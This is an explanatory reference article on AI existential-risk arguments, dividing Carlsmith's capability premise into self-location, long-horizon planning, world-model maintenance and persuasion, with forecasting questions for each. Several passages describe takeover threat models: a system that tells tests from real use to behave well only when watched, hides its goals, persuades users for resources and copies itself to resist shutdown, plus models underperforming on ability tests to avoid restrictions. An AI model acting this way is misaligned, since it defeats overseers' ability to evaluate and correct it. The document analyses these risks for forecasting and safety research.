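# Splitting "advanced capability" in AI risk arguments into separately forecastable abilities

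## The capability premise in arguments for existential risk from AI

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors unable to recover. Some philosophers and computer scientists think artificial intelligence could cause one, mainly because people might build systems with their own objectives and then lose control of them. Many statements of this worry are informal. Others are structured risk arguments, in which the author breaks the path to catastrophe into a series of premises, assigns each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities to estimate the overall risk.

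Arguments for existential risk from AI include a capability premise, usually as the first step. This is the claim that AI systems able to take power from humans will exist by some date. People normally assign it a single probability, although the abilities it covers, from planning to persuasion, differ a good deal.

The probabilities in such a chain are conditional, meaning that each is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose that rain falls on 30% of days in a valley, and that the river floods on 10% of rainy days. The probability of a flood given rain is 10%, and the probability that a day brings both rain and a flood is 30% × 10%, or 3%.

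This trouble is worth taking because premises can be correlated, meaning that learning one is true changes the probability of another. Suppose half the pupils in a school pass mathematics and half pass physics. If the two results were independent, a quarter of the pupils would pass both. But pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, and if 80% of those who pass mathematics also pass physics, then 40% pass both. Conditional probabilities account for correlation between premises, provided the forecaster actually assumes the earlier premises are true when judging the next. When a single premise contains several claims, the forecaster has to account for the correlation among them by intuition.

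### Carlsmith's six premises

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of the case for AI risk, treats the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) as a leading formulation of that case. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems whose objectives have gone wrong try to gain and keep power because power helps with almost any objective. All six premises are about what happens by 2070. The table uses Thorstad's labels and Carlsmith's credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities), and the last column gives the running product of the credences. "APS systems" is Carlsmith's name for the dangerous kind of AI system.

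| Premise | What it claims | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
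| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that violate one of the premises but still end badly. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new credences for the six premises, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from a different view of AI capability.

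He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also says the method itself can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case each added premise lowers the total more than it should. But he thinks short arguments can mislead too, because a single broad premise can hide several separate things that all have to happen.

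As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The probability for alignment difficulty fell from 40% in the longer version to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without such incentives a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying. The claim is the same, but its probability depends on what the forecaster assumes. The capability premise is unchanged, at 65% in both versions.

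### The three properties inside the premise

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and Carlsmith defines each part. A system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring "significant power in today's world" to whoever performs them at a high level. It engages in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", based on models of the world. It has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning represent fairly accurately "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over people or the world around them. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could use these models to say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

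A system can have one of these properties and lack another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner by Carlsmith's standard, but it had no strategic awareness because it modeled only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not be writing the plan to pursue an objective of its own. The capability premise requires all three properties in one system, though that system may consist of many smaller ones working together. Carlsmith's 65% is for all three properties together, and he gives no separate figure for any of them.

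Some of his uncertainty about whether the properties will arrive together is counted under the incentives premise. He expects the combination mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful for so many tasks. But the 20% probability he gives to the incentives premise being false largely reflects the chance that they are less useful than they look, and that collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, end up doing the valuable work. A reader who doubts that the abilities will arrive together could therefore count that doubt under either premise, and two readers with the same doubt could easily choose differently.

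Carlsmith's account of advanced capability covers several kinds of task, including scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and social persuasion and manipulation. A system need only outperform the best humans on "some set" of these tasks, and he does not say which set. A system that surpasses every human engineer but is clumsy with people would qualify, and so would one that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything but is poor at science. Carlsmith's survey of routes to power shows that these systems would be dangerous in quite different ways. The persuasive system could recruit human helpers, steer political debate or weaken the institutions that might stop it. A system that relied on inventing new technology might need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which take time. Carlsmith also accepts that the kinds of performance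 that bring power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

He keeps the definition loose on purpose, so that it covers any system whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously. He therefore errs towards including weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat even in large numbers. In a footnote, he describes the condition as closer to necessary than sufficient for danger. He adds that he has "yet to hear a good capability threshold" that is both, and doubts that one exists.

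If he is right, no single level of ability marks the point where danger begins, and a forecast of when systems will cross the danger threshold depends on where the forecaster draws it. For example, Thorstad notes that one could resist Carlsmith's argument by questioning whether systems powerful enough to disempower humanity will be feasible by 2070. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith set. A critic could be right that no such system will exist by 2070 even if the capability premise, as Carlsmith defined it, turns out to be true.

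### Broader words for the same step

Carlsmith's definition is among the more detailed ones. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the standard argument in three steps before criticising it. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Second, if they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The outline gives no probabilities or date, and its only description of the capability required is the word "superhuman".

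In Grace's outline, "superhuman" can refer to quite different abilities. To support the last step, the outline gives two ways superhuman systems might take control. They might destroy humanity quickly, for instance through extraordinary skill at designing technology and at strategic scheming, or they might gradually gather resources until humans no longer matter much. Grace objects to "goal-directed" on similar grounds, arguing that the kind of goal-directedness that markets reward may not be the kind that makes most goals deadly. One can raise the same objection to "superhuman", since the abilities that companies pay for need not be the ones that would let a system overpower anybody.

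Other short versions are no more specific. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, reproduces that paper's two-premise argument, in which, over the next few thousand years, AI systems become "extremely powerful" and then destroy humanity. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has one argument about "highly competent" agents and another about a new "species" with abilities superior to those of humans. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the corresponding step is that some systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". This wording defines the ability by the danger, so nobody can check whether a system has reached the level without first settling whether it is dangerous. Carlsmith saw this problem in the term "transformative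 AI", which means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He declined to use it, partly because a transformation of that size is the result he was trying to forecast.

The single word "capability" is adequate for outlining the argument, but it causes difficulty when someone assigns a probability to the premise.

### Disagreement behind a single number

Carlsmith based his 65% on his own view of where AI was heading and on other people's forecasts. The forecasts he lists are about other milestones, including an estimate of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070 and a median of 54% on the public forecasting site Metaculus for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. He also cites answers AI experts gave in 2017. Depending on the wording of the question, their median was above 30% or above 50% for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human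 workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith calls these answers inconsistent and puts little weight on them, but they show how much a forecast of a broad capability can change when only its description changes.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to its superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their combined forecast gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 and 40% to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same date. The two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether the differences justify so large a gap. One superforecaster answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged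 the answers for the public table. The average on the capability premise was 91.5%, so the two answers were at most 17 points apart, and the choice of definition made only a modest difference to that superforecaster's forecast.

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith (2021) published their probabilities beside his own in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The philosopher David Wallace gave the capability premise 10%, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave it 90%. Several reviewers also asked what exactly they were forecasting. Thorstad asked for more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the premise required. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, also raised strategic awareness, and Ben Garfinkel asked about the role of planning.

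The capability premise does not account for most of the disagreement over the final figure. Thorstad gave it 75%, and Nate Soares, who called 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave it 85%. Yet Thorstad's probability of catastrophe was 0.00002% and Soares's was above 77%, a difference that must come almost entirely from the later premises.

Two people can also agree on the probability of the capability premise while disagreeing about how likely each ability is. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will outperform the best humans at research and persuasion, and gives a 65% chance that it will also become a strategically aware planner. A second is certain that AI will become a strategically aware planner, and gives a 65% chance that it will also outperform the best humans at research and persuasion. Both give the capability premise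 65%. An experiment showing that AI systems had become far more persuasive should raise the second forecaster's estimate but not the first's. The two would also worry about different dangers and want different tests.

Carlsmith thought that breaking his argument into many more premises, to bring out anything the existing ones concealed, "might well be valuable", but he did not attempt it. The case for splitting the capability premise depends on whether a single probability for the whole bundle hides disagreements that matter.

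## Four abilities and how to state each as a forecast

The capability premise can be divided into four abilities: self-location, long-horizon planning, world-model maintenance and persuasion. The first three come from what Carlsmith's definition requires of a strategically aware planner, and persuasion comes from his list of tasks that bring power. Other writers have divided the premise differently, and no division is the only correct one.

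### What each ability contributes

Self-location is a system's ability to work out what it is and what situation it is in. The literature usually calls this situational awareness, a term that sometimes covers more general knowledge as well. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, the term includes both a model's ability to distinguish training, testing and real use and its knowledge of facts about itself, such as which company trained it, where its servers are and who has administrative access. A system "knows" something in this sense if it can retrieve and use the information, whether or not it is conscious.

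In a takeover argument, self-location explains how a dangerous system could get through testing. A system that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and badly afterwards. A power-seeking system that lacked only this ability could still plan for months, understand politics and be very persuasive, but it couldn't tell whether an unguarded password was a real opportunity or a trap set by its testers. It would probably give itself away before anyone deployed it. It would also struggle to protect itself, because it wouldn't know which computers it was running on.

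Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out many dependent steps towards a distant goal, and recovering from errors on the way. Recovery is part of the definition because small error rates compound. If a plan has 200 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and a single failure ruins it, the plan succeeds only about 13% of the time. A system that notices and repairs most of its mistakes will do far better with the same error rate. Shevlane and colleagues add that the ability should extend to unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. This matters for takeover because a failed attempt would alert people to the danger.

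A system that lacked only long-horizon planning might win any single argument, but it couldn't turn a series of such wins into lasting control on its own. A person could supply the plan, however. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes provide an ability that a model lacks.

Long-horizon planning comes from Carlsmith's agentic planning, but it requires a long plan and doesn't require the system to have an objective of its own. Carlsmith excludes systems that write plans without having any objective of their own, but he doesn't require the objective to be long-term, and he includes systems that plan only a single action. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies under his definition.

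World-model maintenance means representing how the world works and what state it is in, and keeping that representation accurate as things change. The representation also has to be much broader than AlphaGo's, which covered only the board. A takeover plan would depend on how governments, companies and individuals would react to unprecedented events, and their likely reactions change as officials leave, laws pass and security improves. A system that lacked only this ability could make an excellent plan but still be following it months after the official it depended on had resigned.

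Carlsmith requires a planner to have a model of the world, and strategic awareness requires that model to be good enough to show the effects of gaining power. World-model maintenance draws on both conditions and adds continued learning after training, which Carlsmith doesn't require.

Strategic awareness therefore divides into self-location and world-model maintenance. Carlsmith's rough test covers both with its questions about extra computing power and resisting being turned off. To answer them, a system needs general knowledge about what computing power can do and how people respond to a machine that resists them. It also needs to know that it is such a machine, running on particular computers that particular people can turn off. Someone can have the general knowledge without the self-knowledge. For example, a doctor might read an anonymous case file and correctly predict the course of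 the illness without realising that the file is her own. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* makes a similar separation in an appendix, where it sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own precondition that some systems will know they are AI and will be able to tell training from real use.

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, by honest argument or by manipulation. It is one of the tasks in Carlsmith's account of advanced capability. In a takeover, an AI system could use it to obtain things that people control. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, describes a sequence in which a misaligned system uses situational awareness to notice when nobody is monitoring it, deception to hide its goals, and persuasion or coercion to get resources from users. In this sequence, the system then uses the resources to improve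 and copy itself, making itself harder to shut down.

A system that lacked only persuasion couldn't win over an engineer or build a political movement, but if it could hack or trade well enough, it could steal or earn money and pay people to do what it wanted. Lacking persuasion would rule out some ways of gaining power, while lacking self-location, long-horizon planning or world-model maintenance would weaken almost all of them.

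### How other lists divide the same ground

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an evidence review that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. *AI Deception* by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), a survey of research on how AI systems mislead people, arranges nine capabilities in a hierarchy of perceiving the situation, planning what to do and performing the plan. The table shows where each list places the four abilities.

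| Ability | Bostrom, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8* | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-location | No entry | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Self-knowledge; situational awareness |
| Long-horizon planning | Strategizing | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | Long-term planning; strategic reasoning |
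| World-model maintenance | No entry | Partly under political strategy | Partly under theory of mind | World-modeling; theory of mind |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| Outside the four | Intelligence amplification; hacking; technology research; economic productivity | Cyber-offense; deception; weapons acquisition; AI development; self-proliferation | Deception; oversight evasion; autonomous replication and adaptation | Goal-directedness; tool use |

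All four lists include planning and persuasion in some form. Only Chen and colleagues have a separate entry for a system's world model, meaning its general picture of the world. Bengio and colleagues come closest with theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want. The other lists may lack this entry because a good world model is useful for almost everything, and people who list dangers tend to leave such abilities out. Shevlane and colleagues say they omitted generically useful abilities, such as understanding text. They mention success in forecasting competitions on world affairs, but as a sign of skill in political strategy.

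The boundaries between abilities also differ from list to list. Chen and colleagues treat situational awareness as a combination of self-knowledge, a world model and theory of mind, and they count recognising the difference between training and deployment as one use of a world model. On their account, self-location partly consists of world-modelling, so the two may be hard to separate in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of how models tend to behave, puts self-understanding and situational awareness under self-proliferation, a system's ability to spread and sustain itself.

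The lists use different thresholds too. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith requires a system to outperform the best humans, and Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as the ability to convince others to believe or do certain things. A forecaster could reasonably consider "persuasion by 2030" very unlikely by Bostrom's standard and nearly certain by Bengio and colleagues' definition.

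### What the four leave out

The most important omissions are hacking, replication and AI research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, includes cyber attacks and AI research among the capabilities that could undermine human control, along with earning or seizing money and computing power. Hacking could give a system access to machines and funds without permission. Replication, in which a system copies itself to new computers, would make it much harder to shut down. Neither follows from the four abilities, since a system that plans and talks brilliantly might know little about computer security.

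The omission of AI research differs from the others because a system good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the other abilities. Bostrom gives the example of a system that uses it to give itself social skills. If such a system appeared, forecasts for all four abilities might need to rise at once, even if its scores on all four were still low.

Because of these omissions, the probability that one system has all four abilities differs from the probability of the capability premise. Suppose the threshold for persuasion is set above the level of the best humans. A system that reached all four thresholds and pursued objectives of its own would probably be an APS system. But a system could also be an APS system without reaching the persuasion threshold, if it were good enough at hacking or engineering. The probability of all four abilities is therefore likely to be lower than the probability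 of the premise, and anyone who uses it instead will tend to underestimate the risk.

A forecaster could reduce this problem by adding hacking as a fifth ability. The case for separating it from Carlsmith's list is as strong as the case for separating persuasion. This section includes persuasion because it acts on people and may depend on different training from technical skills, which makes it a useful test of whether abilities arrive together. Persuasion isn't necessarily more dangerous than hacking.

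### Ability and propensity

An ability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A locksmith can break into most of the houses in a town but doesn't tend to. Shevlane and colleagues separate tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of whether a model would apply them harmfully. Song and colleagues describe propensity as how often and why systems use their control-undermining abilities against their developers' wishes. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition for loss of control, that people deploy the system where it has the opportunity to do harm.

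In Carlsmith's argument, the capability premise mostly concerns ability, and the tendency to seek power comes later. A forecaster who mixes the two may count the same doubt twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that dangerous systems will be possible and, if they are, a 50% chance that some will seek power, which gives a combined 30%. If her doubts about power-seeking also lead her to lower the first figure to 40%, the combined figure falls to 20% without any new evidence.

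Published definitions sometimes mix abilities with behaviours. Bengio and colleagues define persuasion and situational awareness as abilities but deception and oversight evasion as behaviours, so a system that could deceive people but never did would lack deception under their definition. Carlsmith's agentic planning involves both, because a system has to make plans in pursuit of its objectives as well as be able to make them. A system could therefore have all four abilities, with persuasion as its advanced capability, and still not be an APS system.

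Test scores depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it tends to conceal it. A high score is easier to interpret if the model hasn't seen the answers or found a way to cheat. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

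### What makes an ability forecastable

"AI systems will have situational awareness by 2030" is too vague to forecast, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had come true. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting site Metaculus recommends a useful test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is to imagine giving the question to a clairvoyant. If the clairvoyant still couldn't say how the question would turn out, the wording needs work.

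A forecasting question about an ability needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. The measure is the test or experiment, and the threshold is the result that counts as success. The date should be absolute, such as December 31, 2028, because readers interpret "within the next few years" differently. The rule specifies who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the evidence never appears.

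Ordinary words are often vaguer than people expect. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made from cultured animal product for less than $100. The bet specified a price and a deadline, but near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, so the parties needed an arbiter. Words such as "persuade" and "plan" are at least as ambiguous.

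*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, warns against ambiguous terms such as "AGI" and against trivial pathways, in which an uninteresting event decides the question. For example, one successful AI-written cereal advertisement might be enough to resolve "Will an AI system persuade a million people?" as yes.

However, the more exactly someone specifies a test, the less certain it is that the test captures the ability that matters. Song and colleagues divide this problem into three parts. Internal validity means the test measures an actual capability rather than skill at taking tests. External validity means the result carries over to real use. Construct validity means the test measures the abstract concept it is supposed to measure. A question can have a clear outcome even if its test lacks all three kinds of validity.

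Choosing the threshold is especially hard. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts don't agree on what level or combination of capabilities would allow a loss of control. The dangerous level also depends on the world outside the system. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) gives the example of biological weapons, where the skill an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences are. The same is probably true of persuasion, since an organisation is harder to manipulate if three people have to approve every transfer of money instead of one. Forecasters can use a fixed threshold to track how capable systems have become, but they still have to judge how dangerous that makes them.

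### A model question for each ability

The questions in the table are this reference's own examples and don't come from a forecasting site. All four have a deadline of December 31, 2028. A question is void if nobody has run a suitable test by then, so that a lack of testing doesn't count as a lack of ability.

| Ability | Illustrative question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-location | Will an AI model correctly label at least 95% of 1,000 unfamiliar interactions as tests or real use, when half are tests? | A government AI safety institute that assembles the interactions and keeps them secret |
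| Long-horizon planning | Will any AI model have a time horizon of at least 1,000 hours? | METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, through its published central estimate |
| World-model maintenance | After following a simulated company's messages for 90 days, will an AI system correctly answer at least 95% of 500 questions about the company's current state, when every answer has changed at least twice? | Three independent researchers, named when the question opens |
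| Persuasion | In a randomised experiment with at least 5,000 people, will conversations with an AI system change opinions at least twice as much as conversations with experienced human campaigners, measured a month later? | The experimenters, using an analysis plan published in advance |

The main weakness of the self-location question is that the score depends on the quality of the tests. If the institute's tests are clumsy, a model might spot them from made-up names or suspiciously tidy files, and pass with little understanding of its own situation. If the institute then writes more realistic tests, an equally able model might fail. Scores could therefore drop even while models were improving.

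For long-horizon planning, a threshold of 1,000 hours would be hard to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and 1,000 hours is about six months of full-time work. Timing ten people on each of ten such tasks would take 100,000 hours, or roughly fifty years of full-time work. METR would almost certainly have to estimate the lengths of some tasks instead of timing people on them, and the result could depend on how it made the estimates.

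A system might pass the world-model test through good record-keeping alone. If it recorded every change in the company's messages and looked up the latest entry, it could say who was in charge of the budget without being able to predict how that person would react to a hostile takeover bid. Strategic awareness requires such predictions, which are much harder to score because the imagined event usually doesn't happen and nobody learns the right answer.

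The persuasion question measures the average change of opinion among volunteers. A takeover might instead depend on persuading a few people with something to lose, such as an engineer who controls access to a data centre. A system could be twice as good as a campaigner at changing views on tax policy and still fail to persuade the engineer. A system might also win the engineer over by building trust for months, yet be unremarkable at persuading a stranger in a short conversation.

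## The case that the abilities arrive together

Splitting the capability premise is only worthwhile if the four abilities can arrive separately. If any system that gains one soon gains the rest, a forecaster can use the same date for all four, and a single premise loses nothing. A single premise also prevents the mistake of treating the abilities as independent. If each has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and the four always arrive together, the chance of getting all four by then is 60%, but someone who assumed independence would multiply the figures and get 13%.

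### Why capable systems might also plan and understand their situation

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate tasks such as research and military strategy. The systems doing the work may not be strategically aware planners, because a buyer may care only about the results. He gives three reasons to expect that they will be: planning and strategic awareness are useful, the available techniques may favor building systems that have them, and they may emerge as by-products of sophistication.

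He puts the most weight on usefulness. To create and sell a product for a company, an AI system would have to make many connected decisions in an unfamiliar setting, with few chances to start again. A system that can predict the results of its possible actions and choose between them should do much better than one that can't. It would also need to understand what customers, rivals and regulators are likely to do. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

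Dividing the work among specialised systems doesn't necessarily prevent the abilities from arriving together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate systems to generate plans, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and divide the chosen plan into tasks. Together these systems form a strategically aware planner, even though none of them is one individually.

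Self-location needs its own argument, which Carlsmith (2023) gives in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be safe during training. He imagines a robot butler that has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so that it can schedule appointments, and what its abilities are so that it can choose sensible tasks. He thinks much of this also applies to a software assistant that answers emails and books meetings. But he concedes that some valuable work, such as coding, may require less self-location.

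Available techniques could produce the same combination of abilities even for jobs that don't need it. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the cheapest approach may be to build one system that learns new tasks quickly and adapt it to each job. Carlsmith suggests that developers might get such a system by training planners that have a broad understanding of the world. A system that processes insurance claims could then be a capable planner simply because its developer started from a general model. He also points out that a system trained on large amounts of internet text is hard to keep ignorant of its strategic situation.

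Finally, the properties could be by-products that nobody wanted. Carlsmith suggests that a network trained only to predict text might start making and carrying out plans internally because planning is such a useful way of thinking. A system might also infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless. For instance, it might work out from a staff rota when nobody is monitoring it. Carlsmith counts by-products as part of the incentive to build APS systems. If flammable wood is the only material for tables, he says, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones.

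The argument from usefulness relies on guesses about what a task requires. Carlsmith considers the record of inferring what AI systems need to do a task from what humans need "quite poor". He notes that the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

### Danger as a matter of overall strategic skill

One can also defend a single premise without predicting that the abilities will develop in step. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post by the user benwr, treats skill at real-world strategic action as the ability that matters, and sets the threshold at an AI agent that is better at it than the best groups of humans. Benwr associates this skill with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It includes predicting individuals and groups, social skills such as persuasion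 and coalition-building, and planning over years while adjusting to events. It therefore already covers long-horizon planning, world-model maintenance and persuasion. The post doesn't list self-location, but an agent could hardly plan for years among people who might turn it off without understanding its own position.

If danger depends on overall strategic skill, a forecaster who waits for high scores on all four abilities could miss a dangerous system, because a good strategist can compensate for a weakness. benwr points out that a system that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone else to solve it.

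This is a good reason to measure strategic skill as a whole, but it doesn't show that the parts will arrive at the same time. The post itself describes strategic action as a broad space of skills, no more a single capability than intelligence is. An agent might be very good at predicting elections but very bad at keeping allies. If it can't compensate for that weakness, it becomes dangerous only when the slower skill catches up, so a forecaster would want to know which skill is slower.

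The threshold is also hard to specify. It depends on an agent's resources as well as its intelligence, so a brilliant agent confined to a laptop with no money wouldn't reach it. One commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that the threshold rises as people become more capable, for instance by using AI, so AI systems might never cross it. benwr agreed this was possible but expected AI systems to be able to use many of the same improvements.

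### When one ability produces another

A stronger version of the case is that one ability will cause others. The usual candidate is AI research, on the view that once AI systems can do it, they will quickly give themselves every other ability. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls this almost the default story of AI progress. He cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicts systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of coding being fully automated. If so, planning, persuasion and other abilities could all reach dangerous levels too quickly for separate forecasts to matter.

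Reed describes this view but rejects it, because he thinks AI systems need practice on real problems that a data centre can't supply. The post on strategic skill raises a related doubt. AI systems that improve themselves very quickly would have to learn about people mostly without interacting with them, and might not become superhuman strategists that way, although benwr doesn't find this plausible.

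In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model to reason better also increases its situational awareness. They divide situational awareness into five levels. At the lowest, a model recognises that it is an AI. It then learns to tell testing from real use, to understand how its developers trained it, to reason about how its answers affect its future, and finally to predict its own behaviour. The table lists each step of their argument and the support for it.

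| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A valid rule of logic is valid for every subject, including the reasoner itself | Proof from the definition of validity |
| Training that improves a model's general reasoning also improves its reasoning about itself | Argument that the same parts of the network process both; no test |
| Models already have some information about themselves | Observation that models can name their developer and say when their training data ends |
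| A better reasoner draws more conclusions from this information | Argument; no test |
| The extra conclusions amount to greater situational awareness | The definition of the five levels; no test |

They conclude that no general method can improve a model's reasoning about the outside world while provably preventing it from reasoning better about itself.

The proof in the first row shows that a rule is valid, but not that a particular reasoner will apply it well to a particular subject. Many people reason very well about chess but badly about their own marriages. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step, which is plausible because developers do train general-purpose networks. But that step is a claim about how training generalises, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

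The fourth step also has a problem. Sahoo and colleagues say that better reasoning never removes a conclusion the model could already reach, but good reasoners also abandon bad inferences. In one of their examples, a model reasons that safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions and so does this conversation, so it is probably a safety test. The model then reasons that developers retrain models that fail such tests, so it might be modified if it fails. They present this as deduction, but the first inference isn't valid, because a novelist researching a murder might ask the same questions. A better reasoner might be less sure that it was being tested.

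They also propose that improvements in different kinds of reasoning reinforce one another. Let *d*, *i* and *a* be the gains in deduction (drawing out what premises imply), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). The gain in situational awareness is then proportional to

(1 + *d*)(1 + *i*)(1 + *a*) − 1.

A gain of 0.9 in deduction alone gives 0.9, while gains of 0.3 in all three abilities give about 1.2, a third more. This illustrates what it would mean for the abilities to reinforce each other, but the formula is an assumption and was not fitted to any data.

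Sahoo and colleagues propose a "Mirror Test" that would measure situational awareness before and after reasoning training, but they don't run it. The closest evidence is in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that larger models are better at detecting when they are being tested. This supports the argument only indirectly, because larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than their reasoning.

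### One underlying ability or many separate purchases

The everyday evidence for treating advanced capability as a single premise is that each new AI model tends to beat its predecessor on many tests at once. The research organisation Epoch AI describes two possible explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

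AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which suggests a contingent world. But early large language models, trained only to predict the next word, beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which suggests a deep one. Reed illustrates the contingent world with Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. By its description, a single engineer spends a week on each environment to correct one failure in a leading model.

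Epoch AI finds high correlations even between scores on tests of different kinds, but those correlations don't show whether improving one ability improves the others. Expensive hotels tend to have better beds and breakfasts than cheap ones because their owners have more money to spend on both, not because better beds improve the breakfast. Likewise, a developer who pays for better coding, mathematics and writing will produce a model that improves at all three, even if none of those improvements caused the others.

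Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general intelligence, and Godfrey Thomson replied that they could arise from overlap in what the tests draw on. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Their scores might rise together because the models share a mechanism, or because they learn from much the same data and later models are better at everything. Some of the improvement may not be general. *AI in 2025*, an online review of the year, describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real general gains, test material leaking into training data, and developers training for particular tests.

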